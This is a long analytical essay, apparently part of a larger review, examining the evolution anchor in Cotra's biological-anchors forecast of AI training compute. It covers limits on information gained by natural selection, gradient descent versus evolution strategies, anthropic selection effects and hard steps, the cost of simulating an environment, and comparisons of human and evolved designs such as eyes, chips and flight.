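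The physicist David MacKay reached a very different limit in 1999. In his model, which Worden describes in order to reject it, a genome consists of G switches, each in a good or bad state, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and the less fit half dies. The population gains up to about one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation, but can gain on the order of √G bits if parents also recombine their genes through sex.

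Worden takes the human genome to hold about 10^8 bits of information (G), so √G is 10,000. If each bit is a switch set at random, the average child has 50 million good switches, with a standard deviation of half √G, or 5,000. Removing the worse half of the children raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 4,000 switches. The survivors' children inherit new combinations and vary by a similar amount, so the next generation can repeat the gain. Correcting the remaining 50 million switches would take 50 million generations at one switch per generation, but only about 12,500 at 4,000 per generation, or somewhat more because the variation shrinks as good switches become more common.

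Worden objects that fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. Cells depend on chains of chemical reactions, and if one enzyme in a chain doesn't work, the others are useless. The problem is worse for a complex organ such as the brain, where many details must be right at once. He also points out that good variants are much rarer than bad ones and that a species may need many generations to discover one. These are strong objections to using √G to predict how fast brains evolved, but they don't show that Worden's own limit is correct.

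Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different evolutionary outcomes away from what chance alone would produce. In each generation, the information gained is at most

k × N × C

where N is the size of the population, C measures how much fitness varies within it, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. They explain that earlier limits, including Worden's, were so much stricter because they came from models that left out chance. If a beneficial gene takes over a population in a single generation, selection gains only one bit per unit of C. Weak selection over many generations can gain as many as N bits per unit.

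Natural selection can therefore be quite efficient, measured by how much animals have to differ in reproductive success. But a computer uses compute on every candidate it tests, however well that candidate does. Hledík and colleagues mention that, for this reason, breeders and users of genetic algorithms often measure the resources a search uses by its population size. If the better half of the candidates reproduce, C is one bit, and an asexual search gains at most one bit per candidate. When candidates barely differ in fitness, the maximum gain is far lower. Very harsh selection doesn't solve this, because it removes variation that the population would need later.

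We can use this limit to check Cotra's figures, although neither she nor Hledík and colleagues do so. The human genome's 750 megabytes amount to 6 × 10^9 bits. An ideal search that had to find all of them, gained one bit from each test, and used 10^24 FLOP per test would need 6 × 10^33 FLOP. That is about twice the median of Cotra's genome anchor and more than seven orders of magnitude below 10^41. Much of the genome may be irrelevant to intelligence, which would reduce the requirement. But the theorem gives only a maximum, and a real search might gain far less than one useful bit per test.

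Some selection adds no information and only removes copying errors. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and selection has to remove them just to keep a species as it is. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) gives limits on how many genes selection can maintain. If each gene mutates with probability μ, an asexual species can maintain about 1/μ genes and a sexual species as many as 1/μ^2. For a mutation rate of one in a million, that is a million genes without sex and up to a trillion with it. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains the difference by the same square-root rule as in MacKay's model. If individuals carry N harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the worse half carries about √N more than the better half, so removing the worse half eliminates many mutations at once. A programmer could avoid this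 maintenance entirely because computers copy files without errors, but Shulman and Bostrom's list doesn't include it.

### What a gradient adds to a score

These limits apply to searches in which the only information is how well each candidate did. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on gwern.net, compares this to running a business in which the only feedback is whether the company goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions or billions of decisions and gets one bit of information about all of them together, so the owner can't tell whether the accountant, the research budget or the location of the head office was responsible. Comparing a great many companies could show which decisions tend to go with survival, but it would be very slow and expensive.

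Gradient descent avoids this when developers have a formula that connects a network's parameters to its error. A procedure called backpropagation works back through the formula to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, so developers learn from a single trial which way to change every parameter. Backpropagation takes about twice as much computation as running the network, so a trial with it takes about three times as much as a trial without it.

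The value of this depends on the number of parameters, n. A search that sees only scores can still estimate the gradient. It adds random noise to all the parameters, measures how the score changes, and moves the parameters towards the noise if the score improved or away from it if the score got worse. But a random direction in a space of n dimensions is almost at right angles to the direction of steepest improvement, so a single trial gives a very poor estimate. After averaging m trials, a step achieves roughly this fraction of the improvement from a true gradient step:

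m / (m + n)

When the number of trials, m, is far smaller than the number of parameters, n, the fraction is close to m/n. It takes about n trials to get a step half as good as one from backpropagation. Each trial uses a third as much compute as a backpropagation step, so searching this way takes very roughly n/3 times as much compute. That is about eight orders of magnitude for the 7.5 × 10^8 parameters of Cotra's genome anchor, and fourteen for her brain-sized network of 3 × 10^14 parameters.

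The formula assumes that the error is equally curved in every direction, which is close to the worst case. In many networks, the error curves sharply in a few directions and hardly changes in the rest. The penalty then depends on the effective number of directions, which may be far smaller than n, though only experiments can show how much smaller.

### Evolution strategies in practice

Salimans, Ho, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. They used evolution strategies, which work by the method of random noise just described, to train networks to control simulated bodies and play Atari games. Each processor tried a slightly different version of the network and returned a single score. With 1,440 processor cores, the method taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. It did better than a standard gradient-based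 method on 23 of 51 Atari games and worse on the other 28. It needed three to ten times as much game experience to reach similar results, but about a third as much computation for a given amount of experience, because it didn't use backpropagation.

A penalty of three to ten is far below the several hundred thousand that the simple formula predicts for networks with around a million parameters. The penalty was small partly because the comparison was lenient. A video game doesn't supply a formula that connects a player's actions to its score, so the standard method also had to estimate its gradients from noisy trials. Salimans and colleagues argued that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of parameters, since a larger network may have many parameters that do much the same thing.

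The method later worked on networks a thousand times larger. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) used it to fine-tune language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the method beat two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. Each update required only 30 variants of the model. For a model with a billion parameters, the simple formula predicts that such an update would achieve 30 billionths of the improvement from a gradient step, so the experiment could not have worked if the formula were accurate.

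But these models had already learned language through gradient descent, so the evolution strategy only had to adjust skills that were mostly present. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows, Duque and colleagues (2025) also trained a small language model from scratch, using populations of hundreds of thousands. Populations this large were practical because the team used a compressed form of noise that made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but the contrast is what we would expect if earlier gradient training greatly reduces the number of directions that matter.

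The experiments are good evidence against treating n/3 as the typical penalty for searching without gradients. They are weaker evidence about natural selection, because people had chosen each network's architecture and update rule, and the programs searched only for better weights in the inner loop, not for new learning algorithms. Researchers often lack gradients too in the outer loop, where they search for designs. A choice between two kinds of architecture has no gradient, and backpropagation through an entire simulated childhood would require enormous memory. Researchers therefore have only part of gradient descent's advantage over natural selection in that search.

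### Did evolution learn how to search?

Mutations act on genomes that natural selection has already shaped, though the comparison so far has treated them as blind. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the computer scientist Eric Baum estimated very roughly that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. A genome of three billion base pairs has about 10^1,800,000,000 possible sequences, so Baum argued that evolution could not have found good ones by brute force. He thought the organisation of the genome was itself a valuable discovery, because it represents animals in a form that makes useful variants easier to find.

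If one gene controls the length of all four legs, a single mutation can produce a taller animal that still walks properly, whereas separate genes for each leg would have to change together. *How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) develops this idea into a systematic comparison with machine learning. Genes regulate one another through networks of connections, and selection can strengthen connections between traits that have worked well together, much as a neural network learns associations. Later mutations are more likely to produce workable combinations, including some that had not occurred before.

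If this is right, Shulman and Bostrom exaggerated when they wrote that natural selection makes no use of similarities among mutations. Selection can't analyse these similarities, but it can build some of them into the way an animal develops. It is unclear how strong this effect is. Selection usually favours a gene because it helps its carriers now, and better variants in the distant future are a side effect. In sexual species, recombination also tends to separate a gene that improves variation from the successful variants it helped to produce.

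Baum's argument also implies that Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP leaves out the search that produced much of the genome's organisation, because that organisation is older than neurons. A program that began with random connections among simulated neurons would lack it, so researchers would have to provide a good representation themselves or use compute to find one.

Some problems remain hard for a search that uses only scores, however well it organises its variation. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) treated evolution as a restricted form of learning and asked which functions it could find with a reasonable population in a reasonable time. When the inputs are uniformly random, evolution can find some simple rules, such as one that requires several conditions to hold at once, but it can't find parities, which depend on whether the number of active inputs in a hidden group is odd or even.

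With 100 random inputs, any candidate that has the wrong group is right exactly half the time, even if its group differs from the correct one by only one input, so the scores don't show which candidates are close. The search may have to try nearly all of the 2^100, or about 10^30, possible groups. Someone who can see the individual examples and knows a little algebra can write each one as an equation and solve for the group after little more than 100 examples. Ordinary gradient descent generally fails on this problem too, since the gradient is almost the same whichever group is correct. So human insight can sometimes save thirty orders of magnitude where gradients save nothing. But natural selection did produce intelligence, and it could hardly have done so if every step had been like a parity problem, so examples of this kind don't show how much researchers would save in the search for intelligence.

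### Hobbhahn's smaller weight for the evolution anchor

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn revised Cotra's forecast in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, reducing the weight of the evolution anchor from 10% to 3%. He argued that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms, and that people can skip large parts of evolution by building much of their own knowledge into machine learning systems. He also cut the genome anchor from 10% to 1% because he found it implausible to translate bytes of the genome into parameters of a neural network.

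Hobbhahn's median date for when enough computation would be available was about 2036, compared with about 2052 in Cotra's report. The evolution anchor explains only a little of that difference, because it shifts just seven percentage points of probability. Hobbhahn also assumed that a transformative model would need about thirty times less computing speed than Cotra did, and that algorithms would improve roughly twice as fast. In a separate estimate that reflected his wider uncertainty, he gave the evolution anchor 5%, but he warned that the weights in that estimate also accounted for things the model left out, such as wars and pandemics, so their exact values meant little.

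In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) review criticisms of the anchor and list Hobbhahn's as one that lowers the estimate by an amount he did not quantify. They also distinguish between the computation evolution used and the computation people would need to repeat something like it with modern methods. Hobbhahn's reasons concern only the second. They are good reasons to doubt that researchers will need the full 10^41 FLOP, and that doubt is enough to justify reducing the anchor's weight.

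But the reduction from 10% to 3% is a judgement, and the argument about gradients doesn't determine that number. The reduction also makes the anchor less likely without changing its compute estimate. Someone who agrees that evolution was wasteful in these ways, but still expects researchers to need a long search over designs, should keep the 10% weight and lower the compute estimate instead. Applying the smallest of Shulman and Bostrom's three savings would lower the anchor to 10^36 FLOP, between Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon estimates.

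## Does evolution's success set an upper limit on the cost?

Forecasters who can't tell how much computation researchers will save might still be able to set an upper limit on how much they will need. If researchers search at least as well as natural selection did, training a system as capable as a person should take no more computation than natural selection used to produce human intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt call this a "soft upper bound". Sempere finds this argument more persuasive than most forecasting arguments because he accepts that rerunning evolution would very probably produce something as intelligent as humans, and this doesn't depend on any opinion about current machine learning.

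*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* sets a similar limit by counting lives. A million generations of a billion mammals make 10^15 lives, and the post puts their total at 10^39 to 10^43 FLOP, or 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP per life. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is in the middle of the range for the total.

The limit depends on three assumptions:

1. The total includes everything that people would have to compute to repeat evolution's search.
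2. Researchers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection, over a range of designs that includes a general intelligence.
3. A planet like Earth usually produces intelligence, so one repetition would probably be enough.

Each of them is open to a serious objection.

### The cost of a world to live in

Sempere objects that Cotra counted only the computation done by nervous systems. Neurons respond to what an animal sees, smells and touches, so simulating them also requires simulating the animal's surroundings. He gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its developers had to keep track of the board as well as run the network. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, but simulating the surface of a planet could take a great deal.

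For scale, Sempere mentions the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a £1.2 billion supercomputer for simulating the atmosphere, which runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt used similar comparisons to calculate totals for a billion years, getting 5 × 10^27 FLOP for the Minecraft hardware and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for a slower computer that simulates the atmosphere. Either would add less than a hundred-billionth to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP.

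But a single game of Minecraft can't hold 10^21 worms. A fairer test is how good a world we could simulate by doubling Cotra's total. Her animals perform 10^25 FLOP/s between them, and the Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so giving the environment the same amount of compute would provide 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre. That is equivalent to one computer capable of running Minecraft for every 25 square metres. This seems ample for a mouse, but each of those patches would also contain about 50 million worms. If every worm needed its own such computer, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

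The size of the error therefore depends on how detailed a world the smallest animals need, which nobody knows. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the objection with Sempere, pointed out that an extra 10% would be within the model's precision, whereas a factor of 10^10 would be "a disaster".

### Other ways to count

Some writers have tried to include everything from the start. A blogger called Meandering Moose argued in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* that DNA is what actually changes in evolution, so a true upper limit requires a simulation at the level of molecules. As Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct it, the calculation assumes one operation per atom per second:

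10^10 people × 10^28 atoms each × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The original post gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is a typo. They consider one operation per atom far too low, because atoms interact and the compute required grows faster than the number of atoms. They also find the factor of a million arbitrary, and doubt that every atom in a human body mattered for intelligence.

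Ege Erdil, who wrote *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, started from energy instead. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, which is about 3 × 10^-23 joules at a temperature of 3 kelvin. The Earth receives and radiates about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough for about 10^47 erasures. Erdil then made four rough reductions:

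- two to three orders of magnitude because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four to five because real physical systems are much less efficient than the limit
- two to three because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution
- two because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin

This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt liked this method because the Earth's energy budget is well known, but they replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human body. They divided the energy in a person's food by the computation in the person's brain to get the energy needed for one FLOP. They assumed a human body gets more computation from a joule than the Earth does on average, so the result should still be an upper limit. This limit was about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, and a version based on the brain's energy use alone gave 6 × 10^40.

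The change in efficiency alone can't explain the lower total of 2 × 10^40 FLOP. A body uses about 100 watts, so if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, each joule yields 10^13 FLOP. At that rate, the Earth's energy over a billion years would supply enough for 4 × 10^46 FLOP, which is more than Erdil's figure. The six orders of magnitude between 4 × 10^46 and 2 × 10^40 must come from some other reduction, presumably for sunlight that never powered any information processing. The lower total is also the top of a range that goes down to 2 × 10^35, with a best guess of 2 × 10^37. Ahuja and Schmidt warn that the whole conversion from energy to FLOP "might be fundamentally flawed".

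| What the total covers | FLOP | Multiple of Cotra's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 | 1 |
| Energy, at a human body's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10^40 | 0.2 |
| Energy, from the Landauer limit (Erdil) | 10^45 | 10^4 |
| Nervous systems, with a Minecraft computer for every worm | 5 × 10^48 | 5 × 10^7 |
| Every atom (Meandering Moose) | 10^60 | 10^19 |

Neither energy total resolves Sempere's objection. They limit how much information processing could have happened on Earth, but simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself. For example, simulating an insect's flight can involve calculating how air moves around it, which real flight doesn't require.

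### Would a simpler world be enough?

Ten years before Sempere, Shulman and Bostrom considered how much compute it would take to simulate the environment. They thought it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that imitates nature most closely. Natural environments reward fast instincts and sharp eyesight, whereas an engineer could design tests that reward abstract reasoning. Researchers were already developing AI programs in very abstract settings, such as theorem proving and simple games. Shulman and Bostrom rejected testing candidates in robots instead of a simulation, because evolution in real time might take millions of years.

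Cotra makes a similar assumption in her report. A model that learns from text, images or video needs almost no computation for its environment. She understood video games to require roughly as much computation as the programs that play them. She was less confident about a system that had to learn in a rich simulated world, but still expected the model to account for most of the computation.

This is a good reason to think that researchers won't need to simulate a planet, but it replaces a measurement with a guess about engineering. The limit was attractive because it relied on something that had already happened, and evolution has never produced intelligence in a world of theorem-proving exercises. Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this problem when they spent about fifteen hours looking for the least detailed world that might suffice. They considered simulating only what human senses can perceive,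 but unseen microbes have also influenced human evolution. They gave up partly because any answer would be speculation about what evolution could have needed, rather than a description of what it did need.

### A space of designs to search

Jennifer Lin raised a different problem in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (April 2022). A search takes place within a set of possible designs, called a search space. No amount of computation will find a general intelligence in a space that doesn't contain one, but if researchers make the space broad enough to guarantee that it does, the search may never find it.

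Ahuja and Schmidt summarise Lin's suggestion for another way to calculate the compute required. Researchers would define a space that includes the brain designs evolution explored, then estimate how much computation various search methods would need to find a general intelligence in it. Trying every point on a grid would give an upper limit. The first step is difficult because the brain's connections form a complicated network in which signals travel backwards as well as forwards. The rules by which the brain's state changes from moment to moment also seem more complicated than those in artificial networks, and its structure keeps changing during life. Lin thought that evolution searched a much larger space than the algorithms of 2020 occupy, and that nobody knew how to describe that space.

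The one space we know contains a general intelligence is the space of genomes as living cells interpret them. A laboratory could search it by simulating how each genome builds a body and a brain, but simulating the chemistry of growth would raise the compute required towards the molecular total of 10^60 FLOP. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is enough only if somebody finds a much more compact way to describe brains that still includes whatever makes general intelligence possible.

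A commenter on *A review of the Bio Anchors report* accepted that this could happen but thought it improbable. He described Lin as giving about a 50% chance, and Cotra 10%, to the possibility that the brain has some special architecture that is outside the space of current algorithms and too complex to find by imitating evolution. He thought even 5% was generous, given the progress of AI and what people know about the brain. Lin agreed with this description of her disagreement with Cotra. She replied that anyone who expects the brain to contain a lot of "special sauce" may be "basically unmoved" by the calculations in Cotra's report, and that she wanted more work on estimating how much there is.

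Later events support the commenter. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that Cotra had been right to expect existing methods to keep improving with scale, and that most of the assumptions her contemporaries challenged had held up. This makes it less likely that current architectures are missing something essential. But it does little to restore the upper limit, which was meant to persuade people who doubt that current methods will lead to general intelligence. People who are already convinced by those methods have little use for an estimate based on evolution.

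### Was Earth lucky?

The remaining objection is that evolution may have produced intelligence on Earth by chance, and we would observe that success whether or not it was likely (an observation selection effect). Shulman and Bostrom contrast a "non-hard" scenario, in which most planets with life produce intelligence, with a hard one, in which workable designs are so rare that only one such planet in 10^1000 does.

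If the hard scenario is true, repeating Earth's evolution once would almost certainly fail. Erdil notes that the estimate then has to be divided by the probability of success. If that probability were one in 10^1000, Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP would become 10^1041 FLOP.

How much we can infer from our own existence depends on a disputed question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if tails, he creates a thousand. You wake up and find you are in one of the first ten rooms.

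Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of a reference class, a group of observers that includes you, such as all the people in the rooms. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. So if you are in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of heads is 100/101.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for possibilities in which more observers exist, so before you learn your room number, you should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms exactly cancels that advantage, leaving even odds.

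Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with all evolved observers as the reference class, the fact that humans evolved doesn't favour either the easy or the hard scenario, because all such observers find that they evolved in both. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it favours the easy scenario by a factor of 10^1000, because that scenario has that many times more planets with observers like us. Even if other evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, the result would barely change.

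The self-indication assumption (SIA) may not be enough to support the limit, because it doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few civilisations would find that theirs took 4.5 billion years, as ours did. SIA also raises the probability that we are living in a computer simulation, and a few civilisations per galaxy might be able to run almost as many simulated observers as the available resources allow. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. So even under SIA, one run of a simulated Earth might not produce intelligence.

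Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it, which is also a reason to distrust SIA itself. Readers who find that implication unacceptable need evidence from the history of life.

### What octopuses and crows can show

On SSA, we should expect our own ancestry to include every step that human intelligence required, however improbable. This selection effect gives us no reason to expect the same steps in other lineages, so a step that also happened there probably wasn't very difficult.

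Evolution produced learning, memory and tool use several times from the same simple beginnings, which is good evidence against an extremely improbable step between early nervous systems and animals with these abilities. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows separated from our lineage about 300 million years ago, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 100 million years ago, are another example.

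It is weaker evidence about what came before and after. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possibilities that fit the facts. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily from an early nervous system. The step from a crow or chimpanzee to a human may be hard. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain design, which we observe only because no civilisation would exist without it.

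A shared inheritance can make traits seem more independently evolved than they are. Human, octopus and fly eyes look very different, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. An obscure mechanism in that ancestor's nerve cells might have been just as important for intelligence, and just as lucky. Octopus or crow brains may also use methods that work well up to a point but can't be extended to human-level thought, as a chess program can't be extended to other subjects.

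No other species has reached human-level intelligence, but this doesn't show that the final step was hard, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans already fill the role of dominant tool-user and have caused many extinctions.

### How much could luck add?

The timing of evolution gives some idea of how many unlikely steps it involved. Suppose intelligence required n "hard steps" in order, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the gaps between steps are about equal on average, even if some steps are much harder than others. The time left between the last step and the end of habitability is also about one gap long on average.

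Earth is 4.5 billion years old and has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. In this model, if intelligence requires n hard steps, a planet that evolves it has a probability of f^n of doing so within the first fraction f of its habitable time. For Earth, f is about 0.8, so with seven hard steps only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore practically impossible. But the physicist Brandon Carter used the same timing to argue that intelligence is not very easy to evolve. If it typically took much less than four billion years, it would be strange for us to be the first intelligent species on Earth and to have arrived so late. The evidence suggests that intelligence is rare because of a few hard steps.

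Erdil used this model to estimate how much extra computation would make up for Earth's luck. He relied on the economist Robin Hanson's work on "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand across space. He took from it a rough figure of one such civilisation per 10^20 planets, or a chance of about 10^-20 per planet.

Simulating 10^20 planets would add twenty orders of magnitude, but it is much cheaper to simulate one planet for longer. The AI researcher John Schulman (a different person from Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author) had commented that many separate runs are far less useful than one long run. In Hanson's model the chance of success grows with time raised to the power n. To make it 10^20 times larger, the run has to be longer by a factor of

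10^(20/n)

The correction is a factor of 100 with ten hard steps and about 2,000 with six, which Ahuja and Schmidt give as Hanson's estimate. They report Erdil's conclusion that the correction is probably within six orders of magnitude, which corresponds to three or four hard steps. That would raise Cotra's 10^41 to at most 10^47. With only one hard step, however, the correction would be the full twenty orders of magnitude.

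Erdil also suggested that no correction may be needed. If everything that matters for general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years, and hard steps are typically about 300 million years apart, the relevant changes happened too quickly to be hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom use the same kind of model but conclude more cautiously that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The difference matters because a single improbable change could have followed a wait that began long before the first apes.

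The estimate of six orders of magnitude is reasonable if Hanson's model is roughly right, but it assumes that waiting longer always helps. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which the first nervous system to evolve spreads everywhere and prevents a better kind from evolving, even though it could never lead to human-level intelligence itself. A simulation that reached such a dead end would have to start again, and the total computation would grow in proportion to the number of attempts. Engineers could save computation by recognising the dead end early, but that again relies on their judgement.

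### Which objections count against researchers?

Sempere thought that his objection should change people's forecasts only slightly, by roughly 0.1% to 10%, unless they relied heavily on the evolution anchor. The computation needed to simulate the environment is a problem for the upper limit, but it doesn't suggest that researchers search badly. If evolution needed more computation than Cotra counted, researchers' existing methods compare more favourably with it. Researchers would need more computation themselves only if they also had to train AI in a rich simulated world.

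The selection effect works similarly. If evolution would normally need 10^47 FLOP, Cotra's medium-horizon network, at 3 × 10^34, would use over twelve orders of magnitude less compute than evolution, instead of six or seven. The higher estimate for evolution doesn't reduce the compute the network needs or make it more likely to work, but it weakens the argument that intelligence can't be very difficult to engineer because blind evolution managed it. A forecaster who relied on that argument therefore has less reason to expect researchers to succeed at all.

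Lin's objection counts against both the upper limit and the claim that researchers outdo evolution. Any claim that gradient descent searches better than natural selection has to be about some set of designs. Natural selection worked with genomes and living cells, which could produce a human brain. Researchers may need a million times less computation to find a good design among the networks they know how to describe, but they would still fail if none of those networks can become a general intelligence.

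## Do human designs match what evolution produced?

Researchers could improve designs much faster than natural selection did and still have worse designs, because evolution has had far more time. Suppose they worked a million times faster. After fifty years they would have made as much progress as evolution makes in 50 million years, but nervous systems have been evolving for about 600 million years.

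A forecast needs both the speed of the search, which affects how much computation goes into the outer loop, and the quality of the design, which affects the inner loop. A worse architecture or learning algorithm needs a larger network or more training to reach the same ability.

Filan found it strange that nature could do better than people, who are so much smarter, and asked Cotra why. She answered that people have had much less time. A tiny fraction of humanity had worked on cameras for about a hundred years, whereas evolution had billions of years to produce eyes and many other things. In her view, human designs tend to be worse than nature's but are improving.

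### Eyes, leaves and computer chips

Cotra's first example was the eye, which has more pixels than a camera, takes up less space and takes less energy to make. A phone camera with 10 million pixels costs about $15, enough to buy 300 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity at $0.05 each. An eye has roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells, and its few grams of tissue contain about 0.005 kWh of food energy. On these figures, the camera takes about 60,000 times as much energy to make and has a tenth as many pixels. This overstates the energy needed to make the camera, since its price also covers wages and profits, but these could hardly account for the whole difference.

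In her second example, solar panels and leaves, each design is better on a different measure. Panels convert sunlight into usable energy somewhat more efficiently than leaves do, but they are much more expensive to make. In the late 2010s a large solar plant cost about $1 per watt of capacity. That dollar would buy 20 kWh of electricity, which one watt of panels produces in 20,000 hours of full sun, or about 11 years at five hours a day. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, so they recover the energy used in their growth roughly 8,000 times sooner. This matters a great deal to a plant, which has to build itself from the sunlight it collects, but less to a power company, which can pay for its panels with money from elsewhere.

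Computer chips are closer to the subject of the forecasts. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, as Cotra estimates, and uses 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, performed about 1.7 × 10^11, or 300 times fewer. An ordinary processor from 2000 performed about 2.5 × 10^7, two million times fewer than the brain. The gap shrank by nearly four orders of magnitude in 17 years, although part of the gain came from simpler, less precise arithmetic.

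### Flight

AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, compared two animals and a series of flying machines on two measures of energy efficiency. The first is how far a flyer travels on a given amount of energy, multiplied by its mass. The second is distance alone. These are the average figures for five of them:

| Flyer | Mass × distance per joule (kg·m/J) | Distance per kilojoule (m/kJ) |
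|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

Per kilogram moved, a Boeing 747 is nearly three times as energy-efficient as a monarch butterfly. The butterfly travels about 170 million times as far on the same energy, but it weighs only about half a gram. According to the blog post *flights of wonder*, a monarch can probably fly 100 kilometres on the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry, with some help from the wind.

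AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* has also reversed its overall conclusion on the first measure. An earlier version put evolved designs narrowly ahead, because the albatross was two to eight times as efficient as the 747. In October 2022 the group added the Zephyr, an unmanned solar-powered plane that scores about fifty times as high as the albatross, and concluded that human designs were ahead.

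That reversal depends on leaving out the solar energy the plane collected during its flight. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the 56,000 kilometres the plane flew in 26 days by the energy in its 24 kilograms of batteries, counted once. But the plane recharged from the sun every day. If it used a full charge each night, it used about 26 charges, and its score falls from 111.7 to 4.3. If the motors also used as much energy by day as by night, the score is about 2.1, almost the same as the albatross's. The albatross also gets energy from the wind when it soars, so neither is clearly more efficient.

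Neither measure accounts for speed, although an airliner is much faster than any bird. They also don't separate payload from total mass, which for the 747 includes its own structure and fuel, while the albatross carries little except itself. AI Impacts points out that none of these flyers was designed or selected purely for efficiency. An albatross also has to find food and reproduce. Whether engineers have matched evolution at flight therefore depends on the purpose of the flight.

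### Cotra's model ten times the size of the brain

Cotra told Filan that if human architectures and training methods were as good as evolution's, a transformative model might need only a tenth of the brain's computing power, because it wouldn't have to do everything a person does. But human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse, so the model in her neural network and genome anchors uses ten times the brain's computing power.

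The assumption about design quality affects her forecast by more than the factor of ten. It makes the model a hundred times larger, and because a larger network also needs more data, it multiplies the training compute of her neural network anchors by about 3,600 (60 for each factor of ten in model size), or 3.5 orders of magnitude. Without this penalty, her medium-horizon anchor would fall from 3 × 10^34 to about 10^31 FLOP, which is ten orders of magnitude below evolution's compute instead of 6.5. Her genome anchor would fall only a hundredfold, because the size of the genome fixes its number of parameters.

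Cotra's central estimate assumes that human research greatly reduces the compute needed for the search, but raises the requirement substantially because the resulting design is inferior to evolution's. The size of that increase is a judgement based on a few rough comparisons. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a 2025 discussion that Eliezer Yudkowsky started, a commenter defended Cotra's forecast as the least bad method available and said this style of reasoning "kinda sorta works" in cases where people know the answer. But the claim that human designs lag behind nature's by about the same amount in different fields at a given time worried him, and he called the support for it "very small and fragile". He also asked why one should compare the size of a brain with the size of a network, rather than the computation each uses to learn.

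The commenter sketched a theory that might justify a constant gap across fields. If evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible design, how their designs compare may depend mainly on how much of the design space each has explored, whatever the field. He suggested testing this by checking the gap at earlier dates, since a constant gap implies that engineers improve at similar rates in different fields.

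The examples above don't fit that prediction. Chips became thousands of times more energy-efficient in 17 years, while the 747-400 of the late 1980s was only about 15 times as efficient as the Wright Flyer of 1903, measured by mass and distance. Aircraft may be closer to their physical limits, in which case the theory doesn't apply to them. But then a forecaster would have to know how close brains and neural networks are to their own limits. The comparisons make it reasonable to expect some penalty for human design, but they give little reason to choose a factor of a hundred over ten or a thousand.

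### Does the design have to be as good?

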